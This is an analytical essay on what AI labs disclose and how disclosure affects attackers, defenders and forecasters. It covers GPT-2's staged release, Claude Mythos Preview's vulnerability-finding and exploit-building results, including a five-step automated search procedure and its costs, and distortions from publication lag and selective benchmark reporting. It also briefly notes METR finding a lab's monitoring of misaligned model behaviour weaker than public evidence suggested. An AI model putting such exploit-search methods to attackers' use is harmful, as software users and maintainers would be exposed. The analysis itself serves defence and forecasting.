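| That the task is possible | The risk of spending years on something that can't be done | A warning that attackers may soon do it too |
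| A demonstration, such as ten flaws the model found | Some guesswork about which targets are worth trying and what they cost | Evidence that the claim is true, and ten flaws to fix |
| The method | Much of the trial and error | A way to search their own software, if they have a good enough model |
| The system itself | The cost of building one | A tool they can use at once |

News that a task is possible gives no technical help, but it can change who attempts the task. Suppose a project costs $50 million and success would be worth $150 million. A company that gives the project a 20 per cent chance of working expects to get $30 million back, so it doesn't start. If a rival's announcement raises that estimate to 80 per cent, the expected return is $120 million and the company goes ahead. Such news may do little for a defender. A bank that hears that AI can find flaws in web browsers still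 has to wait for the browser makers to fix the flaws.

A laboratory that runs the system on its own servers can watch what users do and cut them off, but it can't do either once it has published the weights. It can also skip levels of disclosure, as companies do when they sell access to a chatbot without explaining how they trained it.

### GPT-2 and GPT-3

OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 in 2019 was an early *staged release*, in which a developer makes a system available in steps and looks for misuse between them. OpenAI published a paper and the smallest version in February, larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then the two students at Brown University had released their copy, which they built in part from the public code for Grover. Withholding the full model therefore delayed people who couldn't train their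 own by about six months. It is hard to say whether the delay prevented any harm, because GPT-2 may not have been much use to criminals.

In May 2020, OpenAI published a detailed paper on GPT-3 but kept the weights private and sold access through its servers. Ben Cottier studied what happened next in *Understanding the Diffusion of Large Language Models* (2022). Other companies trained comparable models within about a year and a half, but Meta did not share OPT-175B, a deliberate attempt to match GPT-3, with outside researchers until two years after the paper. Cottier identified computing power and skilled engineers as the main obstacles. He suspected that publicity about what GPT-3 could do had mattered more than the technical detail in the paper, since well-funded laboratories could work out much of the detail once they had a reason to spend the money. His judgement rests on one case, in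 which the publicity and the detail came out at nearly the same time, so nobody can cleanly separate their effects.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at breaking into software, and said it did not plan to release the model to the public. The company disclosed a different amount at each of the four levels.

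*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. It demonstrates this in detail only for flaws that already had patches, which were fewer than 1 per cent of those the model had found. One of these was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let a stranger crash a machine over the network.

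They also described how they searched:

1. They put a program and its source code on an isolated machine.
2. The model rated each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw.
3. Separate copies of the model each took one file, starting with the highest rated, with a one-paragraph instruction to find a vulnerability.
4. Each copy read the code, ran the program to test its suspicions and wrote a report with a demonstration exploit.
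5. Another copy checked whether the flaw was real and worth reporting.

About a thousand such runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

Anyone can copy this procedure, but it needs a strong model. Carlini and colleagues did not explain how to build one. They said only that Anthropic had not trained Mythos Preview specifically for these skills, and that the skills came from general improvements in coding and reasoning. If so, there was little special method to copy, and any laboratory that kept improving its general models would probably develop the same skills.

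Only selected defenders received the system itself. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits. It added about 150 organisations in June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026), and in October it opened three tiers of access for security professionals. Anthropic staged access to Mythos Preview by user, unlike OpenAI, which had staged the release of GPT-2 by model size.

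Anthropic mainly argued that other developers, some of them less careful, would soon have similar models, so defenders should search for vulnerabilities first. Carlini and colleagues compare the model to fuzzers, programs that bombard software with random input until it crashes. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but they are now a standard tool for defenders. Carlini and colleagues expect language models to become one too, after a dangerous period.

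*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic was more worried about attacks than about finding flaws. Its previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned known Firefox flaws into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no security training had asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and found a working one the next morning. A public release would therefore have helped many people who could not otherwise have carried out an attack.

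The length of the head start this gave defenders depends on how far the model was ahead of others. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests into one index. The April version of Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent range of three to 13 months. If the rest of the field stayed on that trend, someone else would have had a comparable model by about November 2026, even if Anthropic had announced nothing. On that estimate, defenders had a head start of at most about seven months, and the announcement could have brought a rival's model forward by no more than that.

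Rival laboratories probably learned little from the announcement about what was possible. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found that the model was a step up, but in a field that was already improving quickly. People who run ordinary computer systems learned more, since many of them had not been following the research, and the announcement gave them a reason to install patches faster.

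Anthropic could have approached its partners privately, but with more than 50 organisations involved, the secret would probably not have lasted. But Anthropic sells access to the model, and a claim that a product is too powerful for general release is good advertising, so outsiders had reason to want evidence for it.

### A ledger of secret flaws

Anthropic's evidence for the unpatched flaws is a list of *commitment hashes*. A hash function turns a document into a short string of characters. In practice, nobody can recover the document from the string, and changing a single letter of the document produces a different string. Anthropic publishes the string first and the document later, so anyone can check that it didn't alter the document in between.

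An entry in the ledger contains only the hash and a date until Anthropic has told the project's *maintainers*, the people who look after the software, about the flaw. Anthropic then adds severity ratings, and it names the project and the type of flaw when the disclosure window closes. An attacker who reads the ledger before the window closes learns almost nothing about where to look.

A hash can't show that a flaw is real or serious, and it doesn't reliably show when Anthropic found the flaw. Anthropic (2026) notes on the dashboard containing the ledger that the date comes from its own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or posted the hash.

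The dashboard also counts how many flaws in open-source software have reached each stage. The table combines the November figures with figures from two May sources. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, copied the dashboard's figures to a security mailing list, and Anthropic's update on *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the number of candidates.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
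|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled from 6 to 12 per cent, but the number waiting to be reported grew from about 21,400 to 32,900. At the average rate since May, about 21 reports a day, Anthropic would need more than four years to report them all. These figures overstate the problem somewhat, because some of the flaws waiting to be reported are false alarms or too trivial to report, and the November count includes flaws found by other Claude models.

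People, rather than the model, limit how quickly bugs are fixed. Outside security firms check many of the findings before Anthropic reports them, and maintainers then have to write the patches. Several maintainers told Anthropic they were overwhelmed, and some asked it to slow down. Cimpanu (2026), in *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs*, warned that sorting through AI-written reports from many sources was taking so long that it could delay patches.

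Companies that own their code patched flaws much faster. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview. In three weeks, companies using a public model, Claude Opus 4.7, patched more than 2,100 flaws, mostly in their own software. Early access was therefore much more useful to companies with staff to act on it than to volunteer projects that other people's systems depend on.

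### Why there are so few known attacks

In its report on the first half of 2026, VulnCheck traced 126 published CVE records to the 23,019 findings and knew of attacks on one of those flaws. That flaw, in the website-publishing program Ghost, let anyone read a site's database without logging in. VulnCheck saw attackers try it on vulnerable machines that the company runs to attract them. It concluded that the evidence so far did not support the alarm over AI-found flaws.

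The one attack should be measured against the 126 published flaws rather than all 23,019, because most of the 23,019 were still secret and publication could not have led anyone to them. At VulnCheck's rate of 1.4 per cent for all flaws, attackers would have used about two of the 126, and chance alone would produce one or none nearly half the time, so one attack is not an unusually low number.

There are three possible reasons why no attacks on the remaining flaws have come to light. Defenders may have fixed the flaws in time. Anthropic and the maintainers may have published too little for anyone to connect an attack with a finding. Or Anthropic may have exaggerated how much the model found.

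Successful defence probably explains the Firefox case, since Mozilla repaired the flaws before outsiders knew where they were. It can't explain much about the open-source flaws, because about 4,500 of those Anthropic had reported still had no known patch by November. If attackers have left these unpatched flaws alone, it is for some other reason.

Slow publication makes the count hard to interpret, because VulnCheck can link an attack to one of Anthropic's findings only after somebody publishes a record connecting the two. If a criminal found and used one of the unpublished flaws tomorrow, investigators would see an unknown flaw, and Anthropic's earlier discovery might not become public for months. By November the ledger had grown from its original 1,611 entries to 7,349, and Anthropic's dashboard counted 230 CVE records, so VulnCheck's earlier point that the ledger's lack of growth was a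 sign of hype is out of date.

The charge of exaggeration is partly right. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found it suspicious that almost none of the flaws had patches and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. Anthropic's May update gave three reasons for the low number of patches: most reports were still within the 90-day window, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and maintainers were overloaded. Patches were still scarce in November, long after the first window closed, which suggests that overload was the most important reason.

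Most of the flaws seem to be real. By November, reviewers had confirmed 94 per cent of the 6,376 findings they had checked. But Anthropic chose which findings to send them, giving priority to the most severe, so the rate may differ for the rest.

The severity ratings were less reliable. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that human reviewers agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89 per cent of 198 cases. By May, reviewers had checked 1,752 flaws that the model rated high or critical, and confirmed that only 62 per cent were both real and that severe. These figures measure slightly different things, but the small early sample gave too favourable an impression.

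It is also unclear how much of the achievement was due to the new model. Epoch AI found a clear jump in the ability to build exploits but not to find flaws. At 21 organisations, published high-severity and critical flaws were 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Project Glasswing had paid for an enormous amount of searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In curl, a data transfer program that its developers had already checked with several AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and reported four false alarms.

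So we can infer little from the low number of known attacks about whether Project Glasswing has worked. We should learn more over the next year. If attacks have gone unnoticed because flaws are published slowly, more of them should be discovered as Anthropic names the flaws. Attacks on the same projects should also increase once criminals have models this capable, unless maintainers have caught up by then.

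### Whether outsiders could repeat the discoveries

David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, tested whether an attacker who knew which file contained a flaw could find it with an ordinary AI model. They used six flaws that they could link to Mythos Preview from public patches and statements. They gave three other models the file or files containing each flaw, but no description of it, no internet access and no hint from the patch. The files ranged from about 500 to 4,500 lines. Each model had three attempts at each flaw, and David and Gervais judged by hand whether it had identified the right one.

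| Flaw | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD, data too long for the space reserved for it | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| FFmpeg, memory reused after an error in a JPEG-XS video | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| The other four flaws | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

GPT-5.5 also came across a third flaw while looking for a different one in the same file. The FreeBSD flaw was the most direct, because the code copied data of any length into a 128-byte space. Finding the OpenBSD flaw would have required a model to follow how several rules about network traffic interacted.

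The models rarely lacked ideas, producing 53 candidate flaws between them, but they usually settled early on a plausible one in the right file and missed the flaw that the patch had fixed. Some of those candidates may also have been real flaws, which would be good enough for an attacker who wants any way in. The benchmark therefore measures how well models can repeat a particular discovery rather than how dangerous they are.

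The results probably understate what a determined outsider could do. David and Gervais spent about $150 on all 54 attempts, while Anthropic spent up to $20,000 on OpenBSD alone. A model that finds a flaw one time in three on average will miss it in all three attempts about 30 per cent of the time. Their models could read the code but, unlike Mythos Preview, could not experiment on the running program. The paper calls the second model Claude Opus 4.7, but the identifier it gives contains a date in May 2025, which suggests a much older model.

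Even so, the benchmark suggests that Anthropic's public story gave attackers little help with the unpatched flaws. Someone who read it knew that thousands existed but not which files to open. David and Gervais's models were given that information and still usually failed. Knowing what kind of flaw to look for seems to help more than knowing where it is. Madhavapeddy's agents, for example, worked out an attack on his website from a rough description. Withholding descriptions until there is a patch therefore protects users even when attackers know that an AI has searched the software.

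The announcement may have helped attackers more by publicising the search procedure and its cost. They could use the procedure with any strong model to look for new flaws, without trying to reproduce the ones Anthropic found.

### Copying and parallel discovery

When a second laboratory matches an announced capability soon afterward, it may have copied the first or been about to succeed anyway. Only copying is an effect of the announcement. If a rival would have succeeded on its own in December but succeeds in October after reading the paper, publication sped the rival up by two months, even if every idea it used came from the paper.

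The order in which results appear can be misleading. Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* describes a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL that the security company AISLE found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it. Several other entries in the ledger also had patches that predated Anthropic's report, so those maintainers had not learned of the flaws from Anthropic. Such overlaps are likely, given the high rates of rediscovery that developers now describe. According to *About this dashboard*, Anthropic avoids taking credit for these fixes by counting a flaw as patched only if the patch came after its report.

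In principle, one could measure how much time a published method saves an imitator by giving two identical copies of an AI model the same task, but giving only one of them the paper. If the copy with the paper finished in two days and the other in ten, the paper would have saved eight days. Nobody can run a whole laboratory twice, so for real discoveries we have to ask what each laboratory had found without the other's help.

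Both copying and parallel discovery followed OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026. The hypothesis is about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n yes-or-no variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions that each involve three of them. Under the hypothesis, there is a constant c > 0 such that every method of solving 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. Computer scientists had assumed it in proofs that many other problems are hard.

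On 26 October OpenAI announced a method whose number of steps grows roughly as

2^(O(n · log log n / √(log n))).

The exponent grows more slowly than cn for any fixed c, so the hypothesis is false. Anthropic then published a refutation of its own. Computer scientist Lance Fortnow's blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) reports that Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had also posted proofs by 28 October. These were simpler because neither man was trying to find the fastest possible method.

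According to a Russian science news report, Самойлова's *Модели OpenAI и Anthropic одновременно опровергли гипотезу экспоненциального времени* (2026), the two companies' models reached the result independently, although publication dates alone would suggest that Anthropic, O'Donnell and Kintali all followed OpenAI. O'Donnell and Kintali did build on a proof they could read, and simplifying it took them two days, after specialists had failed at the original task for more than 25 years.

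OpenAI's published proof gave attackers nothing they could use. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the method tries every possibility, just as older methods can, unless the problem has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. If OpenAI had kept its proof secret, Anthropic's published proof would probably have refuted the hypothesis anyway, and O'Donnell and Kintali could have started from that proof instead.

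## What unpublished results do to capability forecasts

Outsiders learned of OpenAI's 3-SAT method on the day the company announced it, so their forecasts could not have accounted for it sooner. People who forecast AI progress usually have this problem, because they work from released models, papers and test scores, while laboratories hold newer results, some of which they never publish.

Publication delays leave the public record out of date, so today's AI looks weaker than it is. *Selective reporting*, which means choosing which results to publish based on what they show, makes the record unrepresentative and can mislead in either direction. A company that publishes only its successes makes its models look more reliable than they are, while one that withholds its most dangerous results makes its models look less capable than they are.

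### When results arrive late

The *publication lag*, L, is the time between a laboratory obtaining a result and outsiders learning of it. Suppose some measure of capability, such as the length of the tasks a model can finish, doubles every d months. Insiders are then ahead of the public record by a factor of

2^(L/d).

If capability doubles every four months and the lag before disclosure is six months, the laboratory's best model is about 2.8 times (2^1.5) as capable as the best one outsiders know about.

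A constant publication lag doesn't affect the growth rate that outsiders measure. If capability doubles every four months and results are published six months late, outsiders still see a doubling every four months, and a forecaster who knows the lag can add six months of growth. A changing lag distorts the measured rate. Suppose the lag grows from three months to nine over a year. The newest public result is three months old at the start of the year and nine months old at the end, so outsiders have seen only six months of progress in twelve. They count one and a half doublings and infer a doubling time of eight months.

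| Lag over the year | Progress outsiders see in 12 months | Doubling time they infer |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 6 months | 12 months' worth | 4 months |
| Grows from 3 to 9 months | 6 months' worth | 8 months |
| Shrinks from 9 to 3 months | 18 months' worth | 2.7 months |

In the last row, a laboratory seems to make a sudden leap when it releases its backlog of models, although its pace of development never changed.

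The error grows when forecasters extrapolate. Suppose a laboratory's capability rises from 1 to 8 over a year, while the lag grows to nine months. The public record then stands at 1.7 at the end of the year. A forecaster who expects a doubling every eight months will predict 4.8 for the end of the following year. If the lag stops growing, the public record will reach 13 by then and the laboratory 64.

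Real forecasts have this weakness because they usually date a model by its release. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, GPT-5 scores 150 in August 2025 and GPT-5.4 Pro scores 158.6 in March 2026, a rise of about 15 points a year. If OpenAI had built both models just as quickly but released the second three months later, the apparent rise would have been about 10 points a year.

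Forecasters could date each result from when the laboratory obtained it. Changes in the delay before publication would then no longer distort the trend, although results from the most recent months would still be missing.

### How far ahead the laboratories are

*The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) pointed out in August 2025 that OpenAI had just released GPT-5 while holding back a model that performed at gold-medal level on the world's most prestigious mathematics competition. The company did not plan to release that model for months. This shows a gap between OpenAI's released and unreleased models, but only in one skill.

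The evaluation group METR provides a broader estimate. Its staff spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) charts the scores of public and internal models on Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index. It dates the internal models from when most Anthropic employees could use them.

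In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton used this chart to compare the best internal model with the best public one on each day from late February to late September. The average gap was about 5 points. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) estimates the recent trend at 29 points a year. At that rate, the gap is about two months of progress.

Two months is probably an underestimate, because a few researchers will have used each model before most of their colleagues could. The figure also covers only one company over seven months. Even after a model is released, insiders keep an advantage because they can run it with far more computing power than most customers can afford.

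Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get* adds that a two-month release delay hides more when progress is faster. According to METR, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. At the old rate of about 15 points a year, that delay hid about 2.5 points of progress, and the same delay now hides about 5.

The lag could also grow. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources who think AI's power is growing faster than people's ability to control it. If the companies stopped releasing new models, the lag would grow by a month every month, and anyone judging by released models would see no progress.

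So far, hidden models seem to have distorted estimates of the level of capability more than estimates of its trend. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that someone who saw only Anthropic's public models could have attributed the recent rise to a single jump when Claude Mythos Preview arrived. The internal models make that explanation hard to defend. But adding the latest of them raised the estimated acceleration only from about 1.7 times to 1.9.

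The blogger nostalgebraist says in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the change in Anthropic's trend is visible even without internal models. On this account, OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it began to train models to reason at length, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. Both companies may have got the same boost from the same technique at different times. METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80 per cent of Anthropic's current acceleration. The two explanations lead to different forecasts, because a boost from one technique happens once, whereas AI that speeds up AI research could keep doing so.

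METR's estimate of the acceleration is uncertain. The 95 per cent range is 1.5 to 2.8 times, and other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including every developer's models lowers the estimate to 1.4. The internal models help outsiders reject one simple account, but the size and cause of the acceleration remain uncertain.

### OpenAI's loss record

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published previously undisclosed figures for the *pretraining loss* of the company's models since GPT-3.5 (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next *token*, a word or piece of a word. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen, in this case OpenAI's own code.

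Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". One gives the model the first three words and notes the probability p it assigned to "chocolate". Doing this for all N tokens in a text gives

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N.

GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, so it typically gave the correct token a probability of 37 per cent. GPT-4 had a loss of 0.91, or 40 per cent. Pachocki says that groundbreaking results in mathematics began with a model with a loss of about 0.76, or 47 per cent.

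*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the record, leaving out one model that OpenAI hasn't released. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham plotted the models by release date, so a shrinking lag between building and releasing models could have made the fall look steeper, but not by this much. To make steady progress look seven times as fast, the lag would have to shrink by six months every month, or by 54 months between February and November. It would therefore have had to start at four and a half years or more, and no company holds back its models for that long.

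A delay between finding an improvement and using it in a large model is more plausible. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) recalls that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once, and says that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining in the two years before. If 24 months of stored-up progress reached the models over six months, on top of the usual progress for those six months, the models would appear to improve at (24 + 6)/6, or five times, the usual rate. Even an OpenAI employee who looked only at finished models would have seen a jump.

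This explanation can account for most of the sevenfold change without assuming any lasting acceleration. Like gw, I'd treat it as the default explanation, though nobody outside OpenAI can test it without knowing when the company found each improvement.

The measurement may also exaggerate the change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 split text into tokens differently from later models. Suppose a model's total loss on a file is 900 over 1,000 tokens, or 0.90 per token. A new model that predicts the file equally well but splits it into 950 longer tokens has a loss of about 0.95 per token. Without a correction, such a switch would have hidden some of the progress before 2026, making the old trend look too flat. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the whole curve's shape is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts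 this, but notes that OpenAI admits the test text is small.

Forecasts depend heavily on which explanation is right. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities once loss falls to between 0.68 and 0.70. The table shows how long loss would take to fall from 0.76 to 0.69 at three rates.

| Rate of fall | Loss per year | Time to reach 0.69 |
|---|---|---|
| The rate since February 2026 continues | 0.156 | 5 months |
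| The average of both periods, if the recent fall was a backlog | 0.047 | 18 months |
| The rate before February 2026 returns | 0.022 | 3 years |

Loss also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its later reasoning model o3. The two had about the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a capability index and o3 scored 149, largely because of reinforcement learning, a later training stage that rewards the model for succeeding at practice tasks. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov) found that among reasoning models with downloadable weights, capability at a given loss still rose 52 per cent as fast as it did for the best such models overall. That may not hold for OpenAI's models, but it suggests that loss can miss about half of the progress.

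GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, although GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later. If OpenAI had published its record of these losses at the end of 2025, many readers would have concluded that AI had stalled, while people using the models could see them improving. OpenAI published the record after the loss had begun to fall steeply. I don't know whether it would have done so if the loss had stayed flat, and forecasters have to allow for the possibility that it wouldn't have.

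### Results that never appear

In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, containing solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model therefore solved or made progress on about 9 per cent of them.

The figure of 372 problems with progress would be nearly useless for forecasting if we didn't know that OpenAI tried 4,000. Suppose that next year a new model makes progress on 744 problems. If OpenAI again tried 4,000, the success rate has doubled. If it tried 8,000, the rate hasn't changed and the company has just spent more on computing. If it tried 16,000, the rate has halved, perhaps because the easy problems have run out.

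Even the 9 per cent needs careful interpretation, because it counts partial progress along with full solutions and depends on how OpenAI chose the problems. The model might also have solved more of them with repeated attempts. The figure is therefore a poor guide to the model's chance of solving a particular problem a mathematician brings to it, but a reasonable baseline for a later model tested on the same problems under the same conditions.

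Financial economists could estimate how much luck had inflated the returns of published anomalies because the papers reported t-statistics, and economists could infer something about the unpublished results from their spread. AI announcements seldom include comparable statistics.

Companies can also select the best of many versions of a model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site let some companies test versions privately and publish only the scores they liked. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

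Testing many versions raises the best score even if none is better than the others. If the scores of 27 equally good models each have a standard error of 10 points, the highest will be about 20 points above the true value on average. New votes after release would gradually remove this excess, but not the advantage of having found, through 27 trials, which style of answer the site's visitors prefer.

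If every company always tested 27 versions, all the scores would be about 20 points too high, but the trend would be the same. A company that goes from testing one version to testing 27, however, gains about 20 points that a forecaster could mistake for progress. Selective reporting is like delay in that a change in the practice distorts a growth forecast more than the practice itself does.

Scores also rise when models have already seen the questions. Once a benchmark is public, its questions and answers spread across the internet and into training data. If a model can truly answer a share p of the questions, and has memorised the answers to a share c of them, its score is

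c + (1 − c) · p.

A model that can answer 60 per cent of a test's questions will score 70 per cent if it has memorised a quarter of them. An equally able earlier model that had seen none of the questions would score ten points lower, so the rise in scores would not reflect any gain in ability. Wang's stock-market test probably shows the same effect, since one model did better on earnings announcements from before its training data ended than on later ones.

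Developers can also train for the kind of task a benchmark contains without copying its questions. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI used four measures to test whether progress sped up around the time reasoning models appeared. Three rose faster, but the fourth, based on a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML V2, rose at a steady rate. WeirdML V2 gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not concentrated on such conditions. If that is right, the other three measures partly reflect what developers chose to train for and overstate progress on tasks they have not targeted.

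A high score may not mean that the work is good enough to use. METR's *Notes* summarise a check on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real software. The check found that about half of the repairs that passed the automatic tests would not have satisfied the software's maintainers. Forecasters who treat a rising score as a rising share of finished work will expect AI's effects sooner than they will happen.

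Inflated scores and withheld models bias forecasts in opposite directions, but we have no reason to expect the errors to cancel. A company may exaggerate how well its public chatbot writes code while keeping secret a model that is much better at breaking into computers. Forecasts of programmers' productivity would then be too high, and forecasts of cyberattacks too low.

### Informing forecasters without arming attackers

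Forecasters need dates, scores and the number of attempts, which overlap only a little with the working method or model access that attackers need. Companies could therefore publish far more than they do without making attacks easier.

Aggregate trends are the simplest thing to publish. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23 per cent in March. Forecasters can learn a good deal from these figures about how soon AI might do much of a laboratory's research, without criminals gaining anything they could use.

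When one company publishes its figures, it can also lead another to publish its own. Less than two weeks after OpenAI published its loss record, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and noted that laboratories rarely share this kind of data.

Companies that publish voluntarily choose what to measure and when to reveal it, which biases forecasts. They could remove much of this bias by promising to publish the same measures every quarter, whatever the results, with the number of attempts and the date of each result. If a result is too dangerous to describe, the company could immediately post a hash of it, as Anthropic does with software flaws. Forecasters could then date the result correctly once the company released the details.

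Outside evaluators can check what a company leaves out of its public statements. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read the private version of the same report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speedup might plausibly have passed two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one indicator in the private figures. The public statement was defensible, but a forecaster could have taken it to mean a speedup of 1.3.

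METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

METR's October 2026 review of a different section of the same risk report, on misaligned behaviour, depended even more on private evidence. METR's best guess was again that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. But examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so readers of that version would have trusted the monitoring too much.

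Access to private data isn't always decisive. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report, from February, and found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence that emerged after the report. It judged the published evidence inadequate. An outside reader with the survey data could have found the same mistake.

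The main weakness of outside review is that the company controls what the reviewer may publish. In its assessment of Anthropic's research speed, METR could state its main conclusions and say where Anthropic had removed something, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers can see the estimate of 1.9 times but have to trust METR about the rest.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions. Unless they do, nobody can tell a careful evaluator from one who is too friendly with the company. This seems right to me, but a summary from an evaluator with real access is still much better than none. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher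 Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. If specialists were that far off, forecasters with less contact with the laboratories probably were too.

Short tests just before a release are less useful for forecasting, because the result is already old by then. Outsiders also often can't judge how thorough the tests were. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a compilation of public statements, notes that for many models nobody disclosed how much time the outside testers had.

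### Reports to governments

Governments can demand information that companies won't publish, and keep it confidential. As of late 2026, the main US and European rules do this only in part.

| | What the developer provides | What it does for forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| US voluntary framework (June 2026) | Government access to top models up to 30 days before release | Shortens the government's lag by a month at most |
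| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months | Covers models before release, but reports risks rather than capabilities |
| EU code of practice (July 2025) | A safety report on each of the most advanced models by the time it goes on the EU market | Standardises what companies report, but only around the time of release |

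The American framework rests on an executive order that disclaims any licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that it is a licensing system in practice, since the government has already forced Anthropic to withdraw models and OpenAI to limit a release. For a forecaster, the timing of access matters more than the legal label. If a company holds a model for two months before release, 30 days of pre-release access halves the government's lag. If the company holds it for nine months, the government is still eight months behind. With capability doubling every four months, the government would then be planning for models a quarter as capable as those the company already has.

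The public learns even less. The Information reported in November that the Trump administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Officials may now make better forecasts, but nobody outside the government can check them.

SB 53 comes closest to dealing with the lag because it covers models that a company uses only internally. The largest developers send their summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law exempts these summaries from public-records requests, which protects trade secrets and prevents attackers from reading them, but also prevents independent forecasters from doing so. From 2027 the office must publish an anonymised yearly report on serious safety incidents. A similar report on internal capabilities, giving only the range across companies and how it had changed, would be more useful for forecasting and would reveal little about any one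 company.

The European code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. The Act also requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed a set amount of training computation. Officials can then learn early that a large model is coming, but not what it will be able to do.

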